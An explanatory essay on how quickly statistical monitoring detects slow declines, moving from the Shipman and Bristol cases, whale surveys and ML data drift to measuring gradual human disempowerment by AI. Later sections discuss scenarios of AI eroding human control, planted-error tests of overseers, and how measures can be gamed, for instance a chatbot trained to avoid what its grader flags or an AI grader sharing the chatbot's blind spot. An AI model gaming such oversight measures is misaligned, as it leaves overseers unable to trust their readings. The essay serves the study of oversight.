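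Spiegelhalter and Best call the 1985 alarm theoretical, because nobody then had data on death rates among individual GPs' patients. When the Shipman Inquiry commissioned a trial of routine monitoring, the researchers could find usable records only from 1993 onward.

### How many other doctors would the charts have flagged?

Aylin, Best and colleagues (2003), in *Following Shipman*, carried out that trial with CUSUM charts of yearly deaths among the patients of 1,009 GPs in five English health authorities. Death rates varied more than thirtyfold between GPs even after adjustment for age, so the researchers scaled the charts to allow for ordinary differences between doctors. Charts designed to detect an increase of two standard deviations flagged 33 doctors, and charts designed to detect an increase of four flagged 12. Both groups included Shipman.

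The other 11 doctors all came under investigation. *An investigation into GPs with high patient mortality rates* (Billett, Kendall and Old, 2005) covers the five who worked in West Sussex. Deaths among their patients were between 1.45 and 2.39 times the number expected for the patients' age and sex. More than a third of these deaths were in nursing homes, compared with about a tenth nationally, and the doctors with the largest share of nursing-home deaths had the highest death rates.

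Two experienced GPs then read the notes of 153 dead patients and found no evidence of poor care. Neither reviewer would have signed the death certificate for 39 of the patients, but the investigators traced this to missing information in the notes. They described the work as time-consuming and costly, although it covered only one year for each doctor. They also cautioned that having many nursing-home patients explains a high death rate but doesn't show that the homes' care was good.

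Most of these alarms were correct in the statistical sense, because the death rates really were high, but for an innocent reason that the data left out. According to *Could maths have caught Shipman?* (Thomas, 2003), one of the cleared doctors had 29 more deaths than expected in 1999, whereas Shipman's excess in the early 1990s was only about 10 a year. A higher threshold would not have separated the two, but information on which patients lived in nursing homes might have.

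Spiegelhalter and Best put the number of GPs in England and Wales at more than 27,000. If the pilot was typical, monitoring all of them for seven years would flag about 290 innocent doctors at the less sensitive setting and 860 at the more sensitive one.

The number of false alarms also grows with the number of doctors monitored. Thomas reports that Shipman's excess in the early 1990s was 1.7 standard deviations on the trial's scale, rising to 6.6 by 1998. Siegmund's approximation implies that a CUSUM tuned to a step of 1.7σ, and allowed one false alarm per doctor per century, detects such a step after about three yearly readings. Across 27,000 doctors, that setting produces 270 false alarms a year. Reducing them to one a year nationally raises the delay to between six and seven years.

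A witness to the Thirlwall Inquiry, a later public inquiry into murders at an English hospital, estimated in a written statement that the less sensitive chart would have flagged Shipman about 18 months before anyone raised concerns. The witness added that the signal would have identified him as an outlier, not as a murderer. Spiegelhalter and Best likewise recommend using the charts only for screening, followed by a cautious investigation in several stages.

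### The children's heart unit at Bristol

The data were missing in Shipman's case, but staff at the Bristol Royal Infirmary, where surgeons operated on children with heart defects, had been collecting them for years. The Bristol Inquiry's *Final Report* found that mortality there after open-heart surgery on children under one was roughly double that of other English centres in five of the seven years from 1988 to 1994. Between 1991 and 1995, 30 to 35 more of these children died at Bristol than would have died at a typical centre.

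The inquiry describes "a failure to progress", in which mortality fell at other hospitals but not at Bristol. Bristol's own results had not necessarily got worse, so a chart comparing the hospital with its own past might have had nothing to detect.

*An initial synthesis of statistical sources* (Spiegelhalter, 1999) compared Bristol with 11 other centres for the inquiry. In hospital records from 1991 to March 1995, 14% of open-heart operations on children at Bristol ended in death, compared with 7% elsewhere. Bristol had 62 deaths, about 34 more than expected at a typical centre. In the formula above, 62 actual and 28 expected deaths raise the log-likelihood ratio by about 15 over the period. At that rate, after roughly 15 months the data would be 100 times as probable under doubled mortality as under typical mortality.

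This rough calculation overstates the certainty of the result, because it treats the expected number of deaths as known exactly. Hospitals differ in how sick their patients are, and Spiegelhalter had almost no data on severity, so he compared Bristol with the spread of results among the other centres instead of with the national average. Bristol's excess remained clear, but one other centre appeared to have a similar excess among children over one year old, so an alarm system would probably not have flagged Bristol alone.

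The sequential test of Spiegelhalter and Grigg's group could have raised an alarm once the 1991 edition of the voluntary national Cardiac Surgical Register appeared. For comparison, the group applied the test to a team of adult heart surgeons in London and found no significant deviation.

An anaesthetist had noticed a problem earlier. Stephen Bolsin, who joined the hospital in September 1988, told the Bristol Inquiry that he soon became concerned about how long the operations took. By early 1993 he and a colleague had results suggesting high mortality in two types of operation, although the numbers were small and, by his own account, part of the first analysis was wrong.

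The inquiry concluded that Bristol was "awash with data" and that there was enough information from the late 1980s to prompt questions about mortality. But it was unclear who would have received an alarm, because a national advisory group thought the health authorities or the Royal College of Surgeons was monitoring quality, while the Royal College thought the advisory group or the hospital was.

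Both re-analyses were easier than live monitoring would have been, because the analysts knew which doctor and which hospital to examine and roughly when the trouble had occurred. They could also choose a revealing measure. For Shipman, Richard Baker's official audit in 2001 counted death certificates only for people who died at home or in Shipman's practice, since hospital deaths would have added noise. Someone designing a system in 1980 would have had to make these choices for every doctor, without knowing what kind of harm to look for.

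### Would surveys notice if half the whales disappeared?

Government scientists in the United States monitor whales, dolphins and seals to detect declines. In *Lessons from Monitoring Trends in Abundance of Marine Mammals*, Taylor, Martinez and colleagues (2007) defined a precipitous decline as a 50% fall in abundance in 15 years. A fall that large can qualify a stock, meaning a population that the government manages separately, as "depleted" under the Marine Mammal Protection Act. For 127 stocks, they calculated how often recent surveys would miss such a decline, using a one-sided test at the 5% level.

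| Group | Number of stocks | Precipitous declines missed |
|---|---|---|
| Large whales | 23 | 72% |
| Beaked whales | 11 | 90% |
| Dolphins, porpoises and small whales | 69 | 78% |
| Seals and sea lions counted on land | 13 | 5% |
| Seals surveyed on ice | 5 | 100% |
| Polar bears and sea otters | 6 | 55% |

Halving in 15 years means falling by about 4.5% a year, which is not especially slow, but the surveys are few and noisy. The National Academies' *Approaches to Understanding the Cumulative Effects of Stressors on Marine Mammals* (2017) explains that widely dispersed animals are hard to count because their numbers vary so much from place to place, while surveys of rare ones produce small samples. Seals and sea lions that gather on land are much easier to count because observers can count the colony, and the main uncertainty is how many animals were at sea.

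Taylor and her co-authors proposed, among other remedies, a looser significance level. To see how much this can help, suppose a stock halves in 15 years and scientists survey it four times, at five-year intervals, with a typical error of 40% in each estimate. The table gives the approximate chance that a one-sided trend test detects the decline.

| Survey design | Significance level | Chance of detection |
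|---|---|---|
| Three surveys, 40% error | 5% | 16% |
| Four surveys, 40% error | 5% | 23% |
| Four surveys, 20% error | 5% | 52% |
| Sixteen yearly surveys, 40% error | 5% | 65% |
| Four surveys, 40% error | 20% | 63% |

Moving from the 5% to the 20% level helps about as much as quadrupling the number of surveys, and requires no extra surveys. Tolerating more false alarms helps more here than it did for control charts, where it barely shortened the delay, because the trend test has to estimate the noise from the same four surveys. The estimated slope must therefore exceed 2.9 standard errors to pass at the 5% level, but only 1.1 at the 20% level. However, at the 20% level one stable stock in five will appear to be declining. That may be acceptable if the response is another survey, but the people who depend on the fishery will object if the response is to close it.

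Even better surveys take years to detect a slow decline. *Evaluating monitoring methods for cetaceans* considers populations in which observers can recognise individual animals, which reduces the error to 9%. Doubling the effort of an already intensive survey did not reduce it further. With a 9% error, it takes nine years to have an 80% chance of detecting a decline of 5% a year, by which time the population has fallen by 37%. A 95% chance takes 12 years, by which time the population has fallen by 46%. The study recommends acting on the lower level of certainty.

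In *Detecting population trends for US marine mammals*, White, Schakner and colleagues examined how much the agency used its surveys. Of 244 stocks with assessment reports completed between 1995 and 2018, only 49 had any trend analysis. Twelve per cent of those 49 stocks were declining, but this is weak evidence about the other 195, since scientists do not choose at random which stocks to study well.

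White and colleagues also took three of the best-studied stocks, of killer whales, belugas and humpback whales, and removed surveys from the records to see when the known trend could no longer be detected. Seven surveys over more than ten years gave a high chance of detecting it in all three stocks, but the officially recommended three surveys over at least ten years seldom did. This method uses real rather than simulated noise, but it treats the trend in the full record as the true trend. A stock with a weaker trend would need more surveys.

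### Gradual drift in machine-learning data

Companies that deploy machine-learning models have far more observations than whale surveyors do. They train a model on one set of data, and its accuracy can fall if the data it is used on gradually diverge from that set, a change engineers call drift. Companies often cannot measure this accuracy directly, because nobody has labelled the new data with the right answers.

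In *Detection of Data Drift and Outliers Affecting Machine Learning Model Performance* (2020), Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues at IBM Research monitored a model's confidence in its answers. They trained a simple classifier on images of nine of the ten handwritten digits, then fed it 100 batches of 20 images. The first 50 batches contained only those nine digits. After that, the missing digit began to appear, suddenly in some scenarios and gradually in others. In the slowest scenario, its share rose by five percentage points every three batches.

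After each new confidence score, their detector searches again for the best single split in the stream so far. The alarm threshold rises as data accumulate, which keeps the risk of a false alarm constant at each observation. They criticise many earlier drift detectors for repeating an ordinary test without correcting for the repetition. They also suggest that one false alarm per 100 observations is too many when each alarm may force engineers to retrain a model, and that a rate of one per 5,000 may be more suitable.

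They expected sudden changes to be easier to detect than gradual ones that reach the same level. A rough calculation shows how large the difference should be for a well-tuned chart. It assumes that an unfamiliar digit lowers the confidence score by 1σ on average, that the baseline is known and that the ARL<sub>0</sub> is 5,000 images.

| How the new digit enters | Images until the alarm | Share of new digits at the alarm | New digits seen by then |
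|---|---|---|---|
| Suddenly, 100% of images | 14 | 100% | 14 |
| Suddenly, 50% | 44 | 50% | 22 |
| Suddenly, 25% | 130 | 25% | 33 |
| Rising 5 points every batch | 140 | 35% | 28 |
| Rising 5 points every three batches | 260 | 25% | 35 |

The slowest drift takes nearly 19 times as long to detect as the complete switch, but the model processes only two and a half times as many unfamiliar digits before the alarm. If those digits cause the harm, comparing delays greatly overstates the difference between the scenarios. A faster drift can be detected about as quickly as a small sudden change, because the drift soon becomes the larger of the two.

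The weakness of this design is that it measures change indirectly. Ackerman and colleagues acknowledge that their method will probably miss a change in the data that leaves the monitored output the same. If the model misread the new digit with full confidence, the method would raise no alarm, however many images the model processed. Handwritten digits are also a simple case, since the model has only nine possible answers and a confidence score for each. A language model that writes free text has no obvious single number to monitor.

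### Why the results differ

Much of the difference between the whale and digit results comes from the number of observations. A busy system can process 260 images in seconds, while a yearly survey would take 260 years to produce as many readings. Shipman's case shows that a few readings can be enough if the change is large. His yearly excess was already 1.7σ in the early 1990s, so a chart could have detected it within a few years, even with only one reading a year. The hypothetical whale stock declines by only about 0.12σ a year.

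Averaging over a whole institution can hide a serious change in one part of it, because the other parts add noise. When Spiegelhalter and Best wrote, the government was proposing to register patients with practices instead of individual doctors. Suppose each doctor expects about 25 deaths a year, with a standard deviation of five from chance alone. Ten extra deaths are a shift of 2σ for one doctor. In a practice of four doctors, which expects 100 deaths, the same ten are a shift of only 1σ, and by Lorden's formula they take four times as long to detect.

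The digit experiment had the best baseline, 1,000 images known to be free of the new digit. For doctors and hospitals, the baseline was their peers. Comparing hospitals with each other revealed Bristol's failure to improve, but it would miss a decline that affected every hospital equally. Comparing each hospital with its own past would catch a shared decline but could miss a failure to improve like Bristol's. Detecting both kinds of change requires both comparisons, and each adds false alarms.

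None of these quantities explains why years passed at Bristol between the first concerns and any effective response. The data were good enough, but nobody had a duty to examine them. For marine mammals, by contrast, the law requires the National Marine Fisheries Service to report on population trends, but the agency has too few surveys of most stocks to do so.

The service partly avoids this problem with a rule that doesn't require detecting a trend. The rule, described by White and colleagues, caps the number of animals that people may kill each year, mostly by accident in fishing gear. The cap is a minimum estimate of the population, multiplied by half its maximum growth rate and by a safety factor between 0.1 and 1. For 1,000 dolphins with a maximum growth rate of 4% and a safety factor of 0.5, the cap is 10 deaths a year. An imprecise survey lowers the minimum estimate and therefore the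 cap, so uncertainty leads to more caution rather than inaction.

However, the rule covers only the deaths that people cause directly. The northern fur seals of the eastern Pacific declined between 1980 and 2014, yet their cap was 11,295 deaths a year. White and colleagues suggest that something other than fishing may have caused the decline. If so, a limit on deaths in fishing gear would do little to stop it.

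## What would have to be measured to detect a loss of human influence?

Human influence over institutions has no natural unit, unlike deaths, whales or unfamiliar digits, which analysts can count. Anyone who wants to chart that influence has to choose a proxy, and a good proxy depends on how people might lose influence.

### How people could lose influence gradually

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues proposed the hypothesis of gradual disempowerment in 2025, and a version of their paper appeared at a machine-learning conference as *Position*. They start by observing that economies, governments and cultures have on the whole served people tolerably well, for two reasons. People steer these systems directly, by voting and by choosing what to buy. The systems also can't neglect people for long, because they need people to do the work and the thinking.

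AI that replaces human labour and judgement removes the second reason and weakens the first. People would lose wages and the bargaining power that comes with them. AI would make much of what people read and watch, and so shape what they want. The state would depend less on its citizens' work and have less reason to look after them. David Duvenaud, another of the paper's authors, argued in an interview with Robert Wiblin that liberal democracy is a historical "aberration" that arose because states needed educated, free citizens to compete.

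*Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes how people might lose influence without anyone planning it or AI deceiving anyone. A financial firm's AI trades better than people do, so its rivals buy AI too. Later, a company's board overrules its AI and the share price falls sharply, because the AI had the better strategy. Officials discover that they don't understand the systems running public services well enough to change them. People might realise only then that the systems are pursuing measures of success that differ from what is good for them.

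The losses could also reinforce each other. Powerful companies have long influenced governments, and a government that no longer depends on workers has less reason to restrain those companies. People whose culture is made largely by AI might come to believe that handing over more decisions to AI is a good idea.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they all assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose influence. If AI advanced in bursts instead, influence might also fall in bursts, and a chart designed for a steady trend would be poorly suited to detecting the decline.

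### Could delegation leave people more powerful?

Someone who hires a good lawyer gives up many decisions but gets more of what they want. Tom Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that handing decisions to AI that faithfully serves people could likewise increase their effective control, because people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. Davidson adds that even without wages, people could own capital, let AI invest it for them and tax what the AI systems earned.

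Davidson thinks a few people gaining power over everyone else is more likely than all humans losing influence while AI works as intended. Davidson guesses that the second outcome is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

Duvenaud replies that competition undermines people even if each person's AI is perfectly loyal. A company that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't, so its owners have to choose between staying in control and staying in business. Supporters of the hypothesis also distinguish formal from real power. British officials still collect taxes in the King's name, but the King has almost no say in how much they collect or how the government spends the money. Critics answer that kings lost much of their power through civil war and revolution, which nobody could have overlooked.

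If a few owners of AI end up with all the influence, a measure of humanity's total influence will show no change even though most people have lost theirs. A useful indicator therefore has to show both how much influence humans have and who holds it.

Davidson also suggests dealing with the problem as it emerges, because a slow change gives people time to understand it. That plan assumes that someone detects the change early enough. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report for the research organisation RAND, cite theories of a threshold beyond which people may no longer have the skills, institutions or political standing to take decisions back. They add that no widely accepted metrics exist for tracking the erosion. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) similarly warns that people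 in armed forces might cede authority before anyone notices, and suggests looking for the loss with time-series methods or long-running studies.

### Adoption is not influence

The easiest thing to measure is how many people use AI, and that number has risen fast enough to notice without a CUSUM chart. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of more than 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT alone, reached about three years after its release.

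But adoption figures do not measure who makes decisions. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a forum post, gives the example of programmers who let AI write all their code. They have not necessarily lost any power that matters, and many people would say they have gained some. Sharma and colleagues make the same point about lost skills with the example of a sailor who relies on satellite navigation and forgets how to steer by the stars, but still chooses the destination. Also, once everyone uses AI, the adoption figure can't rise any further, however much more influence people lose.

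*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines influence more usefully for this purpose, as people's practical ability, working through institutions, to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI. Two hospitals in which AI reads every scan have the same adoption rate, but people may have much less influence in one than in the other. Doctors in the first might be able to overrule the AI and managers to replace it next month, while nobody in the second can do either.

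Moon and Boudreaux try to measure influence by identifying decisive coalitions, the groups that can settle a decision. A decisive coalition is minimal if it needs every member. If a board of five people decides by majority, any three of them form a minimal coalition, so there are ten, all entirely human. If AI systems take over two of the seats, there are still ten, but only one is all human and three include just one person. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking who belongs to these coalitions, how small they are and how decisive power is distributed among them, up to the extreme case where one minimal coalition settles everything.

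The method works only if the analyst knows who really decides. If the five people keep their seats but an AI draws up the shortlist they choose from, the voting record looks the same as before. Moon and Boudreaux count this control over the agenda as one of three ways people can lose agency. A list of members is not enough to detect it, or to detect that the board approves whatever the AI recommends.

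The forum post therefore suggests studying how people behave and what they understand, by asking people who use AI at work whether they feel disempowered and testing whether they can predict what a system will do. It cautions against formal definitions that equate power with having many options, since someone who has a remote control for the universe but doesn't know what the buttons do isn't very powerful.

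A benefits office could show its staff twenty new claims each month, ask them to predict what the AI will decide, and track their scores over time. It would have to compare the scores with a simple guess, because if the AI approves 95% of claims, someone who always answers "approve" is right 95% of the time. Even a high score wouldn't prove that the staff have influence, since prisoners can often predict exactly what the guards will do without being able to change it.

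### Labour's share of income

The longest record with an obvious connection to the hypothesis is labour's share of income, the part of the value produced that goes to workers as pay and benefits. A falling share suggests that the economy depends less on human work. In the United States, the share was 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). The series is quarterly and goes back to 1947 (Nordqvist, 2026, *U.S. businesses produced more per hour*).

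A chart of the US labor share would have signalled a change long ago, and AI would not have been the reason. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) reports a speech by Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, who said that the share stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001. That was two decades before chatbots became popular. The share has fallen by an average of 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points a year.

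Economists have blamed trade, weaker unions and the growing market power of large firms, among other things. According to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026), Barr thinks AI has displaced relatively few workers so far, and he sees some evidence that it is adding jobs.

To detect the effect of AI, an analyst would have to look for a faster fall in a series that is already falling for reasons nobody fully understands. The analyst would have to estimate the baseline slope, which is harder than estimating a level, and noise can keep such a series above or below its trend for years.

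The result may also depend on how workers' share of income is defined. The figure of 52.8% covers businesses outside farming. Another official measure covers the whole economy and put pay and benefits at 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that this put 2026 on track to be the only year since 1929 with a share below half. A threshold of 50% would have triggered an alarm only on the second measure, so the analyst has to choose the series and the threshold in advance. Official figures also change after publication. The Bureau's second-quarter figure was 52.9% when Nordqvist reported it in August.

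If Davidson is right that people could live well from capital, even a perfectly measured labour share is a poor measure of influence. It also doesn't show which people live well. A chief executive's pay counts as labour income, so the share could hold steady while most workers received a smaller part of it.

### Reversed decisions and planted errors

An organisation that lets its staff overrule an AI can record how often they do so, even daily. A falling reversal rate might mean that the staff have stopped thinking and approve whatever the AI proposes, or that the AI has improved. The table shows how both changes can produce the same figure in an invented example where staff never overturn a correct decision.

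| | AI's decisions that are wrong | Errors that staff catch | Decisions reversed | Errors that take effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10% | 50% | 5% | 5% |
| The AI improves | 2% | 50% | 1% | 1% |
| The staff stop checking | 10% | 10% | 1% | 9% |

The reversal rate falls from 5% to 1% in both later cases, but far fewer errors get through than before in the first case, and almost twice as many get through in the second.

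Testers can tell the two apart by planting errors. The forum post suggests sending human overseers examples that they ought to flag and checking whether they do. Because the tester knows how many errors were planted, the catch rate doesn't depend on how good the AI is. Many airports already test baggage screeners this way, with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. Dividing the reversal rate by the catch rate also estimates how often the AI is wrong, which is 2% in the second row of the table and 10% in the third. This estimate is accurate only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones.

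A catch rate has two statistical advantages over the labour share. First, the organisation can reduce its noise by planting more errors. With 100 planted errors a month and a true catch rate of 80%, the monthly figure has a standard deviation of four percentage points, which falls to two with 400 errors. Second, the organisation can start testing before the AI arrives by planting errors in the work of human colleagues, which gives a baseline. A record of overruled AI decisions can't provide that baseline because it can't start until people are using the AI.

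If real errors are rare, however, planted errors may make staff more attentive than they would otherwise be, because they see errors more often. Someone also has to make sure that planted errors cause no harm when staff miss them.

A reader of the post commented that oversight fails in other ways too. Planted errors tend to cover the failures that testers expect and can easily construct. They leave out failures that come from incentives inside an institution, such as reluctance to act on a warning because of possible legal liability, or a slow response to a correctly identified problem. At Bristol, an anaesthetist noticed the trouble years before anyone acted effectively, so a test of the staff's alertness might have given an excellent result. To cover this gap, an organisation could also record what share of flagged errors it corrects and how long each correction takes.

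Planted errors also cover only part of the definition of influence, because they test only whether people can challenge decisions. A clerk who catches every miscalculated benefit may still have no say in the rules for calculating benefits, or in whether the office keeps the AI.

### Signs of disempowerment in chatbot conversations

Sharma, McCain, Douglas and Duvenaud looked for disempowerment in people's conversations with Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked. They studied individuals, and defined a person as disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs are false, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what someone truly values, so they mostly measured the potential for these things to happen. For example, a conversation scores highly if Claude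 confirms a delusion, or if a user lets it make one personal decision after another.

One study analysed 1.5 million conversations from a single week in December 2025. One version of Claude screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another graded the rest from "none" to "severe". Severe potential for distorting someone's view of reality, the most common of the three severe categories, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 daily. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

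With so many conversations, chance is a minor problem. A rate of 0.076% corresponds to about 1,140 conversations, and random variation would change that number by only about 3%. The accuracy of the grading is less certain. More than 95% of the AI's grades were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so a grader that answered "mild" every time would be within one level of every human grade except "severe".

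Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers measured how the rate had changed using conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. They used more than 500,000 of these, from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the period, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

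The rise came around when Anthropic released new models, but it built up over several months, so Sharma and colleagues doubt the releases fully explain it. Part of it came from a shift towards personal topics, but the rate also rose within those topics. Users may have become more willing to reveal their troubles. The mix of people who leave ratings may also have changed. As models improve, fewer users complain about simple failures, so other kinds of conversation make up a larger share of the ratings. The researchers could not separate these explanations.

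A little over a year of data is also too short for a baseline, particularly if the rate was already rising when the record began. The study used the same grader for old and new conversations, which avoided a common fault. A company continuing the series would have to keep that grader or, as with any change of instrument, run it alongside its successor for a while.

A survey that asks people whether AI has disempowered them would find some kinds of harm and miss others. Users gave a thumbs up to conversations with disempowering potential more often than to conversations in general. Most of those who appeared to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them expressed continued belief rather than regret. However, people who regretted sending a message that Claude had written for them did notice that something was wrong.

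All this is still some way from measuring influence over institutions. Sharma and colleagues describe the loss in Kulveit's hypothesis as more structural and permanent than what they measured. They suggest a link, which is that teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone, and if the people in those teams act less and less on their own values, so will the organisations they work for. A chart of conversations could give early warning of that, but it would not show that a minister who has never used a chatbot can no longer change how an automated department works.

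### Who is tracking this already?

The public dashboard *Tracking AI Influence* collects indicators of AI's growing role in economic, cultural and social systems and displays them beside recent news. Its stated concern is gradual disempowerment, which it describes as a slow shift towards societies that run efficiently but no longer for human ends. The dashboard tracks AI's influence, but a rise in AI's influence is the same as a fall in human influence only if one side's gain is the other's loss, and Davidson objects that this need not be so.

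AI Control Tracker's prototype, *Tracking AI Control Progression*, follows 12 systems in defence, finance, government and infrastructure through six stages, from present-day dependence on AI to complete AI dominance. Such a scale is better at detecting sudden changes than slow ones. A system can drift for years within one stage without its score changing, then move up a stage because someone has reconsidered a borderline case. The stages also describe movement in only one direction, so it is awkward to record an institution taking decisions back from AI.

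The Alesvia initiative plans an observatory with quarterly reports and a public list of incidents in which AI eroded someone's autonomy, such as cases of dependence on a chatbot. Such lists also grow when more people know where to report incidents, so a second source would have to confirm that the incidents themselves had become more common.

Moon and Boudreaux recommend something closer to a control chart, in which governments and organisations would record the human share of decisive coalitions in each field over time and set a minimum for high-stakes fields such as military operations. They would also test whether they could restore human decision-making if they had to. This test is needed because *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost influence and have no realistic way to regain it, and a low reading on the other indicators today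 can't establish the second condition.

### How a measurement can hide the loss

Once people know a number matters, they start to manage it. A department that has to show human oversight can tell its staff to overturn a few decisions each week. A company can train its chatbot to avoid whatever the grader looks for, which may or may not make the chatbot less harmful.

Planted errors are vulnerable in the same way. Suppose staff catch 80% of errors at first, but their attention slips until they catch only 60% of real ones. Meanwhile, they learn to recognise half of the planted errors as tests, perhaps because the fake cases have a similar layout. They catch every error in that half and 60% of the others, so the measured catch rate is still 80%.

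This sort of adaptation harms a trend detector more than ordinary noise does, because it builds up slowly, as the loss of influence would, and usually makes the results look more reassuring. To counter it, testers can keep changing the form of the planted errors, keep some measures secret from the people they assess, and watch several indicators that would be hard to manage at once.

There is also a danger that the people doing the measuring come to rely on the same AI. In Sharma and colleagues' study, Claude graded conversations with Claude, and any blind spot shared by the chatbot and the grader would lower the recorded rate. A trend would still be visible if the blind spot stayed constant, but a growing blind spot could cancel it. If harmful conversations become 10% more common each year, and the share of them that the grader recognises shrinks by a tenth each year, the recorded rate falls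 by 1% a year.

Only a check that doesn't depend on the AI can reveal this, and such checks take a lot of reading when the events are rare. At a rate of one severe case per 1,300 conversations, people would have to read about 130,000 randomly chosen conversations to find 100 severe cases, and privacy rules limit what they may read. Reading only the conversations that the AI has flagged takes much less work, but it can't show what the AI missed.

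More routine statistics are easier to protect. An office that uses AI to sort survey answers can have its staff sort a random sample by hand every year and compare the results. It then has to keep employing people who can do the work. Moon and Boudreaux want organisations to preserve such expertise so that people can take decisions back, and the office would need it even to check whether its figures were still right.

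## How soon could a slow loss of human influence be detected?

No chart of human influence has yet recorded a confirmed slow decline, so nobody knows from experience how soon a chart would signal one. The office and economy examples below use hypothetical figures to show roughly how long the delay would be and what it depends on. They also assume that the indicator tracks influence, which may be harder to achieve than detecting the trend.

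### A falling catch rate

Suppose the staff of a benefits office catch 90% of the errors that testers plant in an AI's decisions, and that rate then starts to fall by 2 percentage points a year. With 100 planted errors a month, chance alone gives the monthly rate a standard deviation (σ) of √(0.9 × 0.1/100), or 3 points. The rate falls by a sixth of a point a month, or about 0.056σ.

Knoth's page on CUSUM charts under drift lists a chart with k = 0.5 and an ARL<sub>0</sub> of 1,730. It signals after 21.6 observations at a slope of 0.05 and after 14.7 at a slope of 0.1. Interpolating between these two delays gives about 20 months for the office. By then the catch rate has fallen by 3.4 points, so the staff miss a third more errors than before.

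If the testers plant 100 errors only once a year, σ is still 3 points, but the catch rate falls by 0.67σ between readings. The same chart takes 4.7 years to signal, by which time the catch rate has fallen by 9.5 points.

This comparison is unfair to the yearly test because an ARL<sub>0</sub> of 1,730 means one false alarm every 144 years on average with monthly readings, but one every 1,730 years with yearly readings. *Should Observations be Grouped for Effective Monitoring of Multivariate Process Variability?* (2019) compares charts with different reading intervals by their average time to signal, which is the average run length multiplied by the time between readings. The dengue-mosquito study that Zwetsloot and colleagues cite also set its false alarm rate in calendar time, allowing one every 10 years for both yearly and monthly data.

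| Planted errors | One false alarm in | Average delay | Fall in catch rate by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 a month | 144 years | 20 months | 3.4 points |
| 100 a year | 1,730 years | 4.7 years | 9.5 points |
| 100 a year | 144 years | 3.7 years | 7.3 points |
| 100 a month | 10 years | 16 months | 2.7 points |
| 100 a year | 10 years | 2.2 years | 4.3 points |

The last three rows are calculations that use the corrected cube-root formula for the monthly test and a one-sided Shewhart chart for the yearly one. The slope per yearly reading is steep enough that a Shewhart chart does about as well as a CUSUM. With one false alarm in 10 years, about an eighth of the monthly chart's alarms and a fifth of the yearly chart's would be due to chance.

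Giving both designs the same false alarm rate removes part of the gap between them. The rest arises because the monthly tests plant twelve times as many errors a year. If the office planted all 1,200 errors in one yearly audit and accepted one false alarm in 144 years, it would detect the decline after about 19 months, as soon as with monthly tests. Monthly tests are still safer, because a yearly audit could miss a sudden collapse in checking for most of a year.

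A catch rate of 90% may be optimistic. *EduPanel* (2026) describes an AI system that rates teaching videos. Experts who checked its ratings caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. At a catch rate of 44%, the monthly σ rises to 5 points, and detecting a decline of 2 points a year takes about 28 months instead of 20.

The office has to chart how often experts object to correct ratings as well as how often they catch planted errors, because staff who become more suspicious of everything will catch more errors without judging any better. *EduPanel* also found that experts often recognised a bad rating without acting on it. They revised their own ratings in 21% of cases where the AI's rating was a planted error, compared with 17% where it was correct.

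### A yearly economic series

Economic statistics don't allow an analyst to plant more cases. Take a yearly series in which human influence shows up as a share of something, with a trend of 0.3 points a year, noise with a σ of 1 point, and an autocorrelation φ of 0.6. The yearly version of the trend formula from Weatherhead and colleagues gives

$$n = \left[\,11.4 \times \frac{1}{0.3} \times \sqrt{\frac{1.6}{0.4}}\,\right]^{2/3} \approx 18 \text{ years}$$

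for a 90% chance of detection, by which time the series has moved 5.4 points. With independent noise, it would take 11 years.

If the analyst estimates φ from 30 yearly readings, Weatherhead and colleagues' formula for the margin of error gives a 95% interval of 11 to 29 years for the wait.

The calculation assumes that the record starts when the trend does. Earlier data help if the series was steady, but many economic series were already moving before AI could have affected them. The analyst then has to detect a change of slope, and the old slope is uncertain too. Regression algebra gives the wait for this case. If the old trend lasted m years and the analyst knows when it changed, the number of years n needed after the change satisfies

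$$\frac{1}{n} = \frac{1}{11.3} - \frac{1}{m},$$

where 11.3 years is the wait with a perfectly known old trend. The table compares this with a series that was steady before AI.

| Years of record before AI's effect | Wait if the level was steady | Wait if the series already had a trend |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14 years | never |
| 20 | 13 years | 26 years |
| 30 | 12 years | 18 years |
| 60 | 12 years | 14 years |

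With only 10 years of earlier data, the chance of detection never reaches 90%, however long the analyst waits. An error in the estimated old slope causes a projection error that grows in proportion to time. The effect the analyst is looking for grows the same way, so later data can't separate the two. The US labour share had been falling for two decades before chatbots. If it had the invented values used here, detecting an extra fall of 0.3 points a year would take until the late 2040s. Even that date assumes the old trend would have continued at the same rate without AI.

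Detecting a trend takes far longer if the series wanders instead of returning to a fixed level. In the example, year-to-year changes have a standard deviation of 0.9 points. A random walk with yearly changes of the same size would look much the same over a decade or two, but detecting the trend in it would take about 98 years, during which the series would move 29 points.

### Watching many indicators at once

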